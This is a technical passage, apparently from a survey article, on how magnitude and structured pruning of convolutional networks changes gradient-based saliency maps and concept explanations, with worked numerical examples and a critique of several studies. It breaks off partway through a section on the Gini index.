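# How Weight Pruning Affects the Interpretability of Convolutional Networks

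## What pruning removes and how a network is explained

A convolutional neural network takes an image and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "church" or "parachute". Its output depends on its weights, often tens of millions of numbers that are adjusted during training to make the scores more accurate. Pruning deletes a share of those weights, usually to save memory, energy and computing time, and often with little loss of accuracy. Interpretability research, largely a separate field, tries to explain what a trained network responds to, for instance by marking the pixels a prediction depended on. Pruning could make this easier, because a smaller network has fewer parts to explain, or harder, because each remaining part may have to represent more.

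### Filters, units and activations

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. A filter is typically three pixels high, three pixels wide and as deep as the number of channels in its input (a colour image has three, for red, green and blue). The network lays the filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the value under it, adds up the products and moves on to the next patch. A simple function then turns negative sums into zeros. The resulting grid of numbers is the filter's activation map, where a high activation means that the patch at that position fits the filter's pattern. A filter and its map make up a unit. The next layer takes all these maps as its input channels, so its filters respond to combinations of the patterns found by the layer before. Early layers respond to edges, later ones to textures, and those near the output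 to parts of objects.

A 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights, so a layer of 64 such filters has 36,864. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network common in pruning research, has about 25 million. Older designs also end in fully connected layers, where every output has its own weight for every input. These layers can have far more weights than the convolutional layers. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) list the weights in each layer of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, and about 59 million of the 61 million are in the three fully connected layers.

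### Magnitude pruning, step by step

Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Han and colleagues set out the version that most later work builds on, and Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, found the same loop behind nearly all the methods in the 81 papers they surveyed:

1. Train the network until its accuracy stops improving.
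2. Rank the weights by absolute value.
3. Build a mask, with a 0 for each weight to delete and a 1 for each weight to keep, and multiply the weights by it.
4. Retrain the surviving weights while the mask holds the deleted ones at zero.
5. Return to step 2 until enough weights are gone.

If a network has the six weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.05, −0.02, 0.3 and −0.7, pruning the third with the smallest magnitudes removes 0.05 and −0.02. The mask is then (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1), with a 0 for each removed weight. Pruning turns a network $f(x; W)$ with weights $W$ into $f(x; M \odot W)$, where $M$ is the mask and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

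Small weights are the natural candidates for pruning because each weight multiplies an input, so one near zero usually changes the sum very little. Trained weights usually follow a bell curve centred on zero, according to *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), so even a low threshold covers most of them. Ranking weights by size is crude because it ignores how the network responds to actual images, and a small weight on a channel with large activations can matter more than a large weight on a channel with small ones. Still, Han and colleagues used this method to cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

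Weights can be ranked within each layer (layer-wise pruning) or across the whole network (global pruning). Suppose one layer has the weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another has 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Layer-wise pruning at 50% deletes the two smallest weights in each layer, while global pruning at 50% deletes the entire second layer. The weights of real layers overlap far more than this, but a global percentage can still involve very uneven cuts across layers. In tests by Blalock and colleagues on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, global pruning gave better accuracy for a given number of remaining weights, and layer-wise pruning did so for a given reduction in arithmetic.

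Pruning can also be uneven across layers without global ranking. Han and colleagues set a separate threshold for each layer of AlexNet after finding that pruning convolutional layers hurt accuracy more. Their final network kept 84% of the weights in the first convolutional layer and between 35% and 38% in the other four, but only 9% in each of the two largest fully connected layers, for a total of 11%. Interpretability studies look at the convolutional filters, which lost a smaller share of their weights than the 89% removed overall. Removing 89% of the weights in a ResNet would affect the filters much more, because most of its weights are in convolutional layers.

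Pruning methods also differ in what they delete. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in the network, so a filter with 576 weights might keep 60 and still produce an activation map. Structured pruning deletes whole filters, often those with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Deleting a filter also removes its activation map and all the weights in the next layer that multiplied that map. Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2023) explain in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* that structured pruning speeds up a network on ordinary hardware, whereas unstructured pruning needs special software or chips to save any time.

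The difference between structured and unstructured pruning matters for interpretability as well as speed, because structured pruning removes some of the units that a researcher would want to explain. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, used unstructured pruning, so their pruned networks could still hold as many interpretable units as the original. They write that they removed the weights with the "highest" magnitudes, which looks like a slip for "lowest", since the works they cite for the method remove the lowest. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and examined both saliency maps and concepts. In a similar slip, their conclusion refers to "structured" pruning, although the procedure they describe is global and unstructured.

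Researchers can also prune a network all at once (one-shot pruning) or over several rounds with retraining in between (iterative pruning). Iterative pruning can usually remove more weights. On AlexNet, Han and colleagues could remove 80% of the weights in a single step without losing accuracy, and 89% over several rounds. Removing 20% of the remaining weights per round has become a common setting.

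A minority of methods prune before any training, using the random initial weights. *Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested both this approach and ordinary pruning after training, using traffic sign classifiers. The two tests differ substantially because a network pruned at the start never has the extra weights to learn with.

### What happens after the cut

Deleting weights normally costs some accuracy, and researchers respond in one of several ways.

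The simplest option after pruning is not to retrain the network. Han and colleagues found that AlexNet could lose about half its connections without retraining before its accuracy began to fall.

Fine-tuning further trains the weights that remain after pruning, starting from the values they had when training ended. It normally uses a small learning rate, the number that sets how far each update moves the weights, so the weights stay close to those values.

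*Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) distinguishes two forms of rewinding. Weight rewinding resets the surviving weights to their values at an earlier point of training and repeats the training from there. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the final weights and repeats only the learning-rate schedule. The paper's ResNet-50 trained for 90 passes through the data, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.4 and ended at 0.0004. Fine-tuning used the final rate throughout, while a full rewind of the schedule returned to the peak rate, which was a thousand times larger. Both forms of rewinding gave better accuracy than fine-tuning across the networks tested, and learning-rate rewinding matched or beat weight rewinding. For that reason, *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) adopted learning-rate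 rewinding, with global pruning of 20% per round.

These choices determine what an interpretability study measures. With no retraining, any change in the explanations comes from the deletion alone. After weight rewinding, the small network learns its task again almost from the beginning and could end up with quite different filters. Frankle and Bau chose rewinding to allow for this, and they warn that ordinary fine-tuning might give different results. Confusingly, both they and Suwal and colleagues, in the ImageNette study, call the retraining "fine-tuning" even though they first reset the surviving weights.

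The practice of resetting weights comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis. Pruned networks had seemed hard to train from scratch and ended up less accurate than the originals. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork that can be trained alone, from its original starting values, to match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. They looked for these "winning tickets" by training a network, deleting the smallest weights and resetting the rest to their starting values. In a small network for handwritten digits, the tickets kept the original accuracy until about 2.9% of the weights were left. With new random starting values, the same subnetworks fell below that accuracy with 21.1% left, so the starting values mattered as well as the pattern of connections. Resetting to the starting values proved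 unreliable in larger networks, so researchers began resetting to values from slightly later in training, which *One ticket to win them all* (2019) calls "late resetting". Frankle and Bau used this kind of reset for ResNet-50.

### Converting between units

Papers report the amount of pruning in measures that can't be compared directly. The least ambiguous is weight sparsity, the percentage of weights removed, and most of the others can be converted to it.

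In iterative pruning each round takes its share from what the previous round left. At 20% per round, a fraction $0.8^n$ of the weights remains after $n$ rounds:

| Rounds at 20% | Weights left | Weights removed | Original size ÷ remaining size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 51.2% | 48.8% | 1.95 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 67.2% | 3.05 |
| 8 | 16.8% | 83.2% | 5.96 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 89.3% | 9.31 |

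Frankle and Bau found that ResNet-50 kept its accuracy down to 16.8% of its parameters, and Renda and colleagues reported no loss at "5.96×" compression. Both are eight rounds of 20%. Other step sizes work the same way. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods* (2023) describes 15 rounds of 10%, which leaves $0.9^{15}$, or 20.6%, and so removes 79.4%. (It has to be 10% of the survivors each time, since 10% of the original weights would run out after ten rounds.)

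If the compression rate $c$ is the original size divided by the remaining size, pruning removes a share $1 - 1/c$ of the weights. Rates of 2, 4, 8 and 32 therefore correspond to removing 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 96.9% of the weights. Going from 8 to 32 adds fewer than ten percentage points to the share removed, but leaves the network with only a quarter of the weights it had at 8.

Many authors use the same words differently. Blalock and colleagues found authors using "compression ratio" for the share of weights removed, and "pruned %" for either the share removed or the share left. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (2024) defines compression as the share left, so removing 99.9% of the weights gives a compression of 0.001. Frankle and Carbin even use "sparsity" for the share left, so their network with a sparsity of 25% has lost three quarters of its weights.

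In structured pruning, the share of filters removed is not the same as the share of weights removed. The number of weights in a convolutional layer is the filter area times the number of input channels times the number of filters. Halving the filters in every layer also halves the input channels of every layer but the first, so it removes about 75% of the weights. The relation is less regular in real networks. *Leveraging Structured Pruning of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compared the two measures on ResNet-50 and on HRNet-48, a network for labelling street scenes, and found that the relation differed between the two networks. Converting a share of filters into a share of weights therefore requires knowing the architecture and which filters were removed.

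### Three ways to draw a saliency map

A saliency map is an image-sized array of scores for how much each pixel mattered to one prediction. Studies of pruning mostly compute these maps with one of three gradient-based methods. A gradient here is the rate at which a class score changes when a pixel or a number inside the network changes slightly.

Vanilla Gradients takes that rate at each pixel as the pixel's score. With $F(\mathbf{x})$ for the score of the chosen class and $x_i$ for the value of pixel $i$,

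$$VG_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\partial F(\mathbf{x})}{\partial x_i}$$

Vanilla Gradients tends to produce noisy maps. It also suffers from saturation, which means that a pixel can be essential to a prediction and still have a gradient of zero. Suppose the class score rises in proportion to a pixel's value until the value reaches 1, then stays flat. At a value of 2, a small change in the pixel doesn't affect the score, so Vanilla Gradients assigns the pixel no importance, even though the whole score depends on it.

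Integrated Gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $\mathbf{x}'$, often plain black, to the actual image:

$$IG_i(\mathbf{x}) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the saturated pixel, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives 1, which is what the pixel contributed. The method's weakness is that its scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because $x_i - x_i'$ is zero, even if the network relied on its blackness to identify the object.

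Grad-CAM works on the activation maps of a late convolutional layer, usually the last. Let $A^k$ be the map of unit $k$ and $Z$ the number of positions in it. The method first averages the gradient of the class score over each map, then adds up the maps with these averages as multipliers and drops whatever is negative:

$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k a_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

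The result, enlarged to the size of the image, usually forms smooth blobs over the object. Its weakness is low resolution. In a ResNet with the usual 224 × 224 pixel input, the last maps are 7 × 7, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels.

The traffic-sign study uses SmoothGrad, which averages Vanilla Gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. Cassano and colleagues include Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a pixel-level gradient method to get finer detail.

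### Concepts, and how they differ from saliency maps

A concept is a visual pattern that people can name, such as a texture, an object part or a kind of scene, tied to something inside the network. In the simplest case, it is tied to a single unit. For example, a filter whose activations are high on grass and low elsewhere has grass as its concept. A concept can also be spread over several units. At any position in an image, a layer's activations form a list with one number per unit, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A concept can be a direction in that space, such as a lot of unit 12 with a little of unit 40. CRAFT, the method that Suwal and colleagues applied to their ImageNette networks, searches for such directions automatically. It cuts many images of one class into patches, collects their activations, and breaks these down into a small set of directions that add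 up to the original activations.

A saliency map marks the places that mattered in one image, while a concept is a pattern found across many images. If a saliency map of a parachute photograph highlights only the canopy, the network might be relying on the canopy's bright colours, its stripes or its curved edge against the sky, and the map would look the same in each case. A list of concepts could distinguish these possibilities, though it would not show which pixels counted in that photograph. Pruning could therefore improve one kind of explanation while making the other worse. Before running their experiments, Suwal and colleagues suggested that heavy pruning might squeeze several features into fewer activation patterns and muddle the concepts, even where the saliency maps became more focused.

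### Two things called sparsity

Papers in this area use "sparsity" both for the share of weights that pruning has set to zero and for the degree to which a saliency map's total score is concentrated on a few pixels. The second is better called saliency concentration, because the definitions don't link it to the first. After unstructured pruning removes 80% of the weights, a typical pixel is still connected to the output through many remaining weights, so its score need not be zero.

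Saliency concentration can also change without pruning. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026), Grad-CAM maps for VGG16, an older network with a plain stack of layers, became much more concentrated as training continued and accuracy rose. The effect was weaker in ResNet50, and the more recent ConvNeXt showed no clear trend. Iterative pruning adds training with every round, and accuracy often shifts by a percentage point or two, so a more concentrated map after pruning may be due partly to the extra training rather than to the missing weights.

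### Three hypotheses

Frankle and Bau describe three ways pruning could affect interpretability, and later studies fit this scheme fairly well even when they measure other things.

Hypothesis A is that pruning does not affect interpretability until it removes enough weights to lower accuracy. If so, the weights that can be removed without lowering accuracy would also be irrelevant to explanations.

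Hypothesis B is that pruning improves interpretability. On this view, surplus weights only obscure a simpler function, and removing them exposes the parts of the network that compute it.

Hypothesis C is that pruning reduces interpretability. A large network can represent many recognisable concepts with a separate unit for each, but as it shrinks, it has to learn compressed representations in which those concepts are harder to find.

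Frankle and Bau's count of interpretable units in ResNet-50 supported A. But different hypotheses could hold at different levels of pruning. Suwal and colleagues predicted B for moderate pruning of their ImageNette networks and, at least for concepts, C for aggressive pruning.

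## How removing weights changes the gradients behind a saliency map

Vanilla Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM all build their maps from gradients, so pruning affects a map largely through its effect on those gradients. Hand calculations on small networks show that deleting weights can make a map either cleaner or noisier.

### A gradient as a sum over paths

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) acts as a gate on each unit's sum, called the pre-activation. The gate is open when the sum is positive, letting it through unchanged, and closed when the sum is negative, replacing it with zero. A small change to a pixel can therefore affect the class score only through units whose gates are open.

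A path runs from one pixel through one unit in each layer to the class score. Every weight along the way multiplies the change, so a path contributes the product of its weights if all its gates are open, and nothing if any gate is closed. The gradient at pixel $i$ is the sum of these contributions:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p \in P_i} \Big( \prod_{w \in p} w \Big) \Big( \prod_{u \in p} g_u(\mathbf{x}) \Big)$$

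Here $P_i$ is the set of paths from pixel $i$ to the score, and $g_u(\mathbf{x})$ is 1 if the gate of unit $u$ is open for the image $\mathbf{x}$ and 0 if it is closed. Integrated Gradients averages this sum over a series of images, each of which can open different gates. Grad-CAM uses only the part of each path from a late layer to the score, but multiplies the result by activation maps that depend on all the earlier weights.

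Each image thus activates its own part of the network. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) shows that, close to a given input, a network computes the same function as a smaller one without the inactive units. Pruning changes the weights in the active part and can also change which units are active.

Deleting a weight removes every path through it, so the fraction of paths that survive shrinks with depth. If pruning removes a random 20% of the weights in each of 16 layers, a path survives with probability $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%. But a fully connected network with 15 hidden layers of 100 units has $10^{30}$ paths from each pixel to the score, so more than $10^{28}$ would remain. Magnitude pruning also does less damage than random deletion, because every path it removes contains at least one small weight.

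Deleting a weight also changes the pre-activation of the unit it fed, which can close the unit's gate if the lost contribution was positive or open it if the contribution was negative. For example, a unit with weights (0.5, −0.3, −0.25) and three inputs of 1 has a pre-activation of −0.05, so its gate is closed. Removing the −0.25 weight, the smallest in magnitude, raises the sum to 0.2 and opens the gate, which adds paths through the unit to the gradient. *S-Cyc* (2021), a paper on learning rates for iterative pruning, gives a rough explanation of the overall shift in pre-activations. A sum with fewer terms varies less, so pre-activations spread over a narrower range. The paper's plots of hidden activations after pruning are consistent with this. But a narrower range doesn't necessarily mean fewer open gates, because a sum can shrink towards zero without changing sign.

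### A deletion that cleans the map

Take a network with three input pixels, two hidden units and one class score. All three pixels have the value 1. The first unit has the weights (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and an output weight of 1, and the second has the weights (0.2, 0.1, −0.25) and an output weight of 0.5. The pre-activations are 1.1 and 0.05, so both gates are open and the score is 1.125. Each pixel has two paths:

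- Pixel 1: 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.0
- Pixel 2: 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15
- Pixel 3: 0.1 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.025

Magnitude pruning deletes the three smallest of the eight weights, which all equal 0.1. The second unit's pre-activation drops to 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, and its gate closes. The table separates the effect of deleting the weights from the effect of closing the gate. It also includes a simple case of retraining, in which the surviving 0.9 weight grows until the score returns to 1.125.

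| Stage | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 1.0 | 0.15 | −0.025 |
| Paths removed, gates as before | 1.0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Second gate closed as well | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| After retraining | 1.125 | 0 | 0 |

The final map has the whole score on one pixel, so it is as clean as it could be. Removing paths would not have produced this map on its own. It made the gradient at pixel 3 five times larger, because the deleted path had almost cancelled the remaining one. The gradient there fell to zero only when the gate closed, and the gate closed because its pre-activation happened to be close to zero.

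### A deletion that adds noise

If pruning closes no gates, removing one of two paths that cancel each other makes a pixel more visible in the map. Suppose a background pixel reaches the score by two paths, both with open gates. The first has weights 0.6 and 0.5 and contributes +0.30 to the pixel's gradient. The second has weights 0.4 and −0.7 and contributes −0.28. The net gradient is 0.02, so the pixel is almost invisible in the map. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weight, 0.4, which removes the second path and raises the gradient to 0.30. If the only other pixel with a nonzero gradient belongs to the object and its gradient stays at 1.0, the background's share of the map's total rises from 2% to 23%.

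Cancellation of this kind is probably common. Trained weights are both positive and negative, so many paths have negative products, and a gradient can be near zero because a large positive sum and a large negative sum nearly cancel. The network may even have learned this cancellation to ignore a background that some of its units respond to. Retraining could restore the cancellation with other weights, but this isn't guaranteed.

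### Does pruning lower the gradient norm?

In the traffic-sign study, Suwal and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect cleaner maps. They start from the gradient norm, the square root of the sum of the squared gradients over all pixels:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial F}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\right\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right)^2}$$

They argue that a large norm means small changes to the image change the output a lot, so the map picks up noise instead of meaningful features. Pruning removes unnecessary weights and leaves a smoother, simpler function, so they expect the pruned network to have a smaller norm than the original. They write this as an inequality that holds "mathematically" but give no proof, and they end the argument by calling the benefit for interpretability a hypothesis.

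The inequality doesn't hold in general, because the small examples violate it. In the first example, pruning lowers the norm from 1.01 to 0.90, but retraining then raises it above its original value, to 1.125, even though the map is still perfectly concentrated. In the second example, with the object pixel at 1.0, deleting one weight raises the norm from 1.00 to 1.04.

Even a lower norm would not guarantee a cleaner map. Halving a network's output weights halves the gradient's norm but leaves each pixel's share of the map unchanged. A gradient of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a norm of 0.87, lower than the 1.01 of the first example before pruning, but its map is uniform grey.

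The norm is also a poor measure of whether the map is stable. It measures how fast the class score changes as the image changes, but a map is stable only if the gradient itself stays the same. In a ReLU network, that depends on the gates. In the first example, pruning leaves the map no further from a sudden change. Before pruning, the second unit is 0.05 above its threshold, and lowering pixel 1 from 1 to 0.7 closes its gate and turns the gradient into (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). After pruning, the unit is 0.05 below the threshold, and raising pixel 1 to 1.3 opens the gate and turns the gradient from (0.9, 0, 0) into (1.0, 0, −0.125).

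Known limits on the gradient may be part of the argument's appeal. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) cites a theorem that gives an upper bound on the gradient norm of the difference between two class scores in a ReLU network, based on the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices. Deleting weights often lowers such a bound, but the true gradient can be far below the bound and can rise while the bound falls. For the background pixel alone, removing the 0.4 weight lowers the product of the two layers' norms from 0.62 to 0.52 but raises the gradient from 0.02 to 0.30.

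Whether the norm usually falls in real networks is an empirical question, and no one seems to have published measurements of it for a trained image classifier before and after pruning. Suwal and colleagues report none. The closest results concern other quantities or other networks:

- *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) analyses the gradient of the outputs with respect to the inputs in networks pruned at initialisation, before any training. To keep its norm stable, the surviving weights need multiplying by $(1-s)^{-1/2}$, where $s$ is the share removed. With 75% removed, that means doubling them. This supports the inequality for untrained networks, but training is free to make the surviving weights larger.
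- *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow* (2020) shows a gradient norm that falls under random pruning. The gradient there is that of the training loss with respect to the weights, which drives learning and does not appear in a saliency map. The paper treats the fall as a problem, since it came with worse accuracy.
- *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training* (2020) reports that gradients change faster during training in sparser networks, and calls the pruned function "less smooth". This again concerns training, so it doesn't refute Suwal and colleagues, but it does count against assuming that fewer weights make a smoother function.

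Suwal and colleagues also draw a parallel with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. In earlier work they cite, this training lowered the gradient norm and gave clearer maps. However, their own adversarially trained networks for American traffic signs produced slightly less concentrated maps than ordinary ones. They did not check whether adversarial training lowered the gradient norm in these networks. If it did, the lower norm did not come with more concentrated maps.

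### Pruning as a regulariser

Suwal and colleagues suggest that pruning acts as a regulariser, meaning that it discourages a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training images, as a penalty on large weights does. In the ImageNette study, they describe pruning as removing redundant pathways, so that the network has to rely on fewer, more essential features. In the traffic-sign study, they add that fewer weights mean fewer active units, which restricts how much information can pass through the network.

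This idea is more plausible than the norm inequality, but it applies only if the network is retrained after pruning, because a regulariser works by affecting what a network learns. It therefore can't explain why maps looked clearer in the traffic-sign networks that Suwal and colleagues pruned without fine-tuning.

Fewer weights also do not necessarily mean fewer features. Filters pass over the whole image, so deleting one weight does not cut off any part of it. Pruning does not necessarily reduce the number of active units either, because deleting weights can turn units on as well as off. Suwal and colleagues did not report how many units were active, which would have been a fairly direct test.

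In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise, that a compressed network has less room for its decision procedure. They expect the network to replace its standard procedure with shortcuts that people find hard to understand. On their view, the features that survive pruning are those that take the least capacity to represent, and a network may need less capacity to identify a parachute by a patch of sky than by the parachute itself. They did not test this mechanism separately either, but they measured what happened to the maps.

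### Same prediction, different explanation

Pruning can change a network's gradients without changing its predictions. In the first worked example, pruning lowers the class score from 1.125 to 0.9, but the predicted class stays the same as long as every other class scores below 0.9. Even nearly identical scores don't imply similar gradients. The functions $x$ and $x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1 while the slope of the second varies between 0 and 2. Retraining after pruning pushes the network toward correct outputs but doesn't directly constrain its gradients.

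Tan (2024), in *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*, tested how much explanations change while predictions stay the same. Tan (2025), in *Evaluable Explainability and Applications to 3D Vision*, describes the experiments in detail. They used a small convolutional classifier for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), with 147,146 parameters and 98.59% accuracy, and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 93.2% accuracy. Tan removed 10% of the parameters at a time, up to 50% for the digits and 40% for the photographs, at first without retraining. To choose which parameters to remove, Tan used two methods that estimate from derivatives how much a deletion would raise the loss. The older one, Optimal Brain Damage, scores each weight by half its square times the second derivative of the loss.

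With half its parameters removed, the digit network still gave the same answer as the original on 98.88% of the test images. Tan then compared the explanations before and after pruning by the rank correlation of the pixel scores, the share of pixels whose score kept its sign, and the overlap between the top 10% of pixels. The six explanation methods included the three gradient-based ones and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network by fixed rules. The other two, LIME and KernelSHAP, hide random parts of the image and fit a simple model to the resulting outputs.

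The table shows how much of the network Tan had removed with Optimal Brain Damage when the overlap of the top pixels fell below 80%.

| Explanation method | Digits, no retraining | Digits, retrained | Photographs, no retraining | Photographs, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Integrated Gradients | 30% | 10% | 40% | not reached |
| Grad-CAM | 20% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
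| LRP | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| LIME | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| KernelSHAP | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the ImageNette study, Suwal and colleagues cite Tan for the finding that explanations can collapse when pruning is not followed by fine-tuning. This finding fits LIME and KernelSHAP well, and LRP on the photographs, but the gradient-based maps changed more gradually. Retraining had no consistent effect. On the digits, it made the maps much less stable under Optimal Brain Damage, but with the other pruning method Integrated Gradients never fell below the 80% mark. On the photographs, the gradient-based maps were about as stable with retraining as without it, or slightly more so.

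For LIME and KernelSHAP, similarity almost disappears after the first 10% of pruning and then hardly changes. This could be mostly sampling noise, because both methods rely on random sampling and can give different maps in two runs on the same unpruned network. Tan does not report how much those maps differ. The gradient-based methods have no such randomness, so their drift is better evidence that pruning changed the maps.

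Tan takes the drift as a sign that the explanation methods are unreliable. Pruning without retraining leaves the important weights untouched, Tan reasons, so the network should still use the same features and get the same explanation. The worked examples suggest that the drift instead reflects a change in the network's function. The gradient of a pruned network is exact for that network, so if it differs from the old gradient, the function has changed around that image, even if the prediction hasn't.

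A similarity measure also doesn't show whether pruning improved a map or damaged it. In the first worked example, the map goes from (1.0, 0.15, −0.025) to (0.9, 0, 0). The top pixel is the same, but Tan's sign agreement treats zero as a separate sign, so only one pixel in three agrees. This low score suggests bad damage, even though most people would say pruning had cleaned the map.

### Maps that miss the object, and a remedy

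Park and colleagues compared saliency maps with the outlines of the objects in the photographs, which shows whether pruning moves the maps closer to the objects or further from them. They trained VGG16 on PASCAL VOC 2012, whose photographs can each contain several labelled objects, and drew Grad-CAM maps for 1,449 images with hand-drawn outlines. In one experiment they removed 20% of the remaining weights in each of 16 rounds, with 30 passes of fine-tuning after each round, which left 0.53 million of the 15.22 million weights. In another they removed whole filters in one step, at a rate of 70%, which left 3.27 million weights.

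They scored only the maps for correct predictions, using two measures. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance, in percent, that a random pixel on the object scores higher than a random pixel off it, so random scoring would give 50 and a perfect map 100. Point accuracy is how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. They measured the network's predictions by mean average precision, which is 100 if, for every class, the network ranks all the images that contain it above all the images that don't.

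| Network | Mean average precision | AUC | Point accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 91.83 | 88.79 | 80.21 |
| Weights removed, ordinary fine-tuning | 87.42 | 84.13 | 75.43 |
| Weights removed, with map matching | 89.96 | 88.45 | 79.25 |
| Filters removed, ordinary fine-tuning | 83.76 | 79.98 | 75.29 |
| Filters removed, with map matching | 89.07 | 88.34 | 81.08 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, Grad-CAM maps from both pruned networks fit the objects less well. (An appendix gives the AUC after weight removal as 84.72 instead of 84.13, a small difference.) LRP and two related methods also lost between two and four points of AUC after weight removal. But both networks also became less accurate, by 4 and 8 points, so the experiment doesn't quite show that pruning worsens the maps without worsening the predictions. Comparing only correct predictions helps, but a weaker network may reach some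 of its correct answers for worse reasons.

In a second experiment, on ImageNet, Park and colleagues removed 60% of VGG16's weights in one cut and fine-tuned the network for 10 passes. Classification accuracy barely changed, from 73.37% to 73.31%, but the AUC fell from 81.64 to 76.01. Point accuracy fell by less than one point, so the brightest spot landed on the object almost as often as before, while the rest of the map fitted the object less well. Removing 90% of the weights lowered classification accuracy by three points but the AUC only a little further, to 75.43. Such a small further drop would be odd if the missing weights caused the whole decline in AUC. The fine-tuning may have caused part of it, but Park and colleagues did not report results for an unpruned network with the same fine-tuning.

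Their remedy is to make the old map part of the training target. During fine-tuning, a penalty is added to the usual loss $L$ for any difference between the pruned network's map $M_s$ and the unpruned network's map $M_t$ at the last convolutional layer:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \beta \left\| \frac{M_s}{\|M_s\|_2} - \frac{M_t}{\|M_t\|_2} \right\|_2$$

$\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing each map by its own norm makes the penalty depend only on the pattern, not the overall size, a distinction missing from the gradient-norm argument.

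Park and colleagues tried matching three kinds of map between the pruned and unpruned networks. The simplest is the sum of all units' squared activation maps, regardless of class. Matching it after weight removal raised the AUC from 84.13 to 86.67. Matching Grad-CAM maps for the unpruned network's top class raised the AUC to 88.22. It reached the 88.45 in the table when some units were also randomly left out at each step to keep the pruned network from imitating the map only superficially. Matching also improved predictions, perhaps because the unpruned network's maps contain information that the class labels lack. On ImageNet, matching brought the AUC back to 80.88 with 60% of the weights removed and to 80.63 with 90% removed.

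Training a network to reproduce Grad-CAM maps should improve its Grad-CAM maps, so Park and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over to other explanation methods. They carried over only partly. The researchers also deleted the pixels that the maps ranked highest and trained a new classifier on what was left. Its performance fell almost as much with maps from the matched network as with maps from the full one, which suggests that the matched maps marked informative pixels. Both checks used small networks trained to imitate a larger one, not pruned networks. The method also uses the unpruned network's maps as the standard, so if that network relied on the background, matching would teach the pruned one to do the same.

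## Whether saliency maps become more concentrated and more faithful

Park and colleagues needed hand-drawn outlines of the objects to score their saliency maps. The Gini index and Remove and Debias (ROAD) don't require outlines. The Gini index measures how concentrated a map's saliency is, and ROAD measures how faithful the map is, meaning how well its ranking of pixels matches what the network's output depends on. Suwal and colleagues used both in their ImageNette and traffic-sign studies, which supply most of the numbers behind the claim that pruning sharpens saliency maps.

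Concentration and faithfulness need not go together. A map with its whole score on one pixel is as concentrated as possible, but it is unfaithful if that pixel does not affect the network's output. A faithful map has to be diffuse if the network recognises a lawn by texture that fills the image.

### The Gini index

Economists use the Gini index to measure how unequally a population shares its wealth. In a saliency map, pixels take the place of people and absolute scores take the place of wealth. With the $d$ absolute scores sorted from the smallest, $s_{(1)}$, to the largest, $s_{(d)}$, the index is

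$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{s_{(k)}}{\sum_j s_{(j)}} \cdot \frac{d - k + \frac{1}{2}}{d}$$

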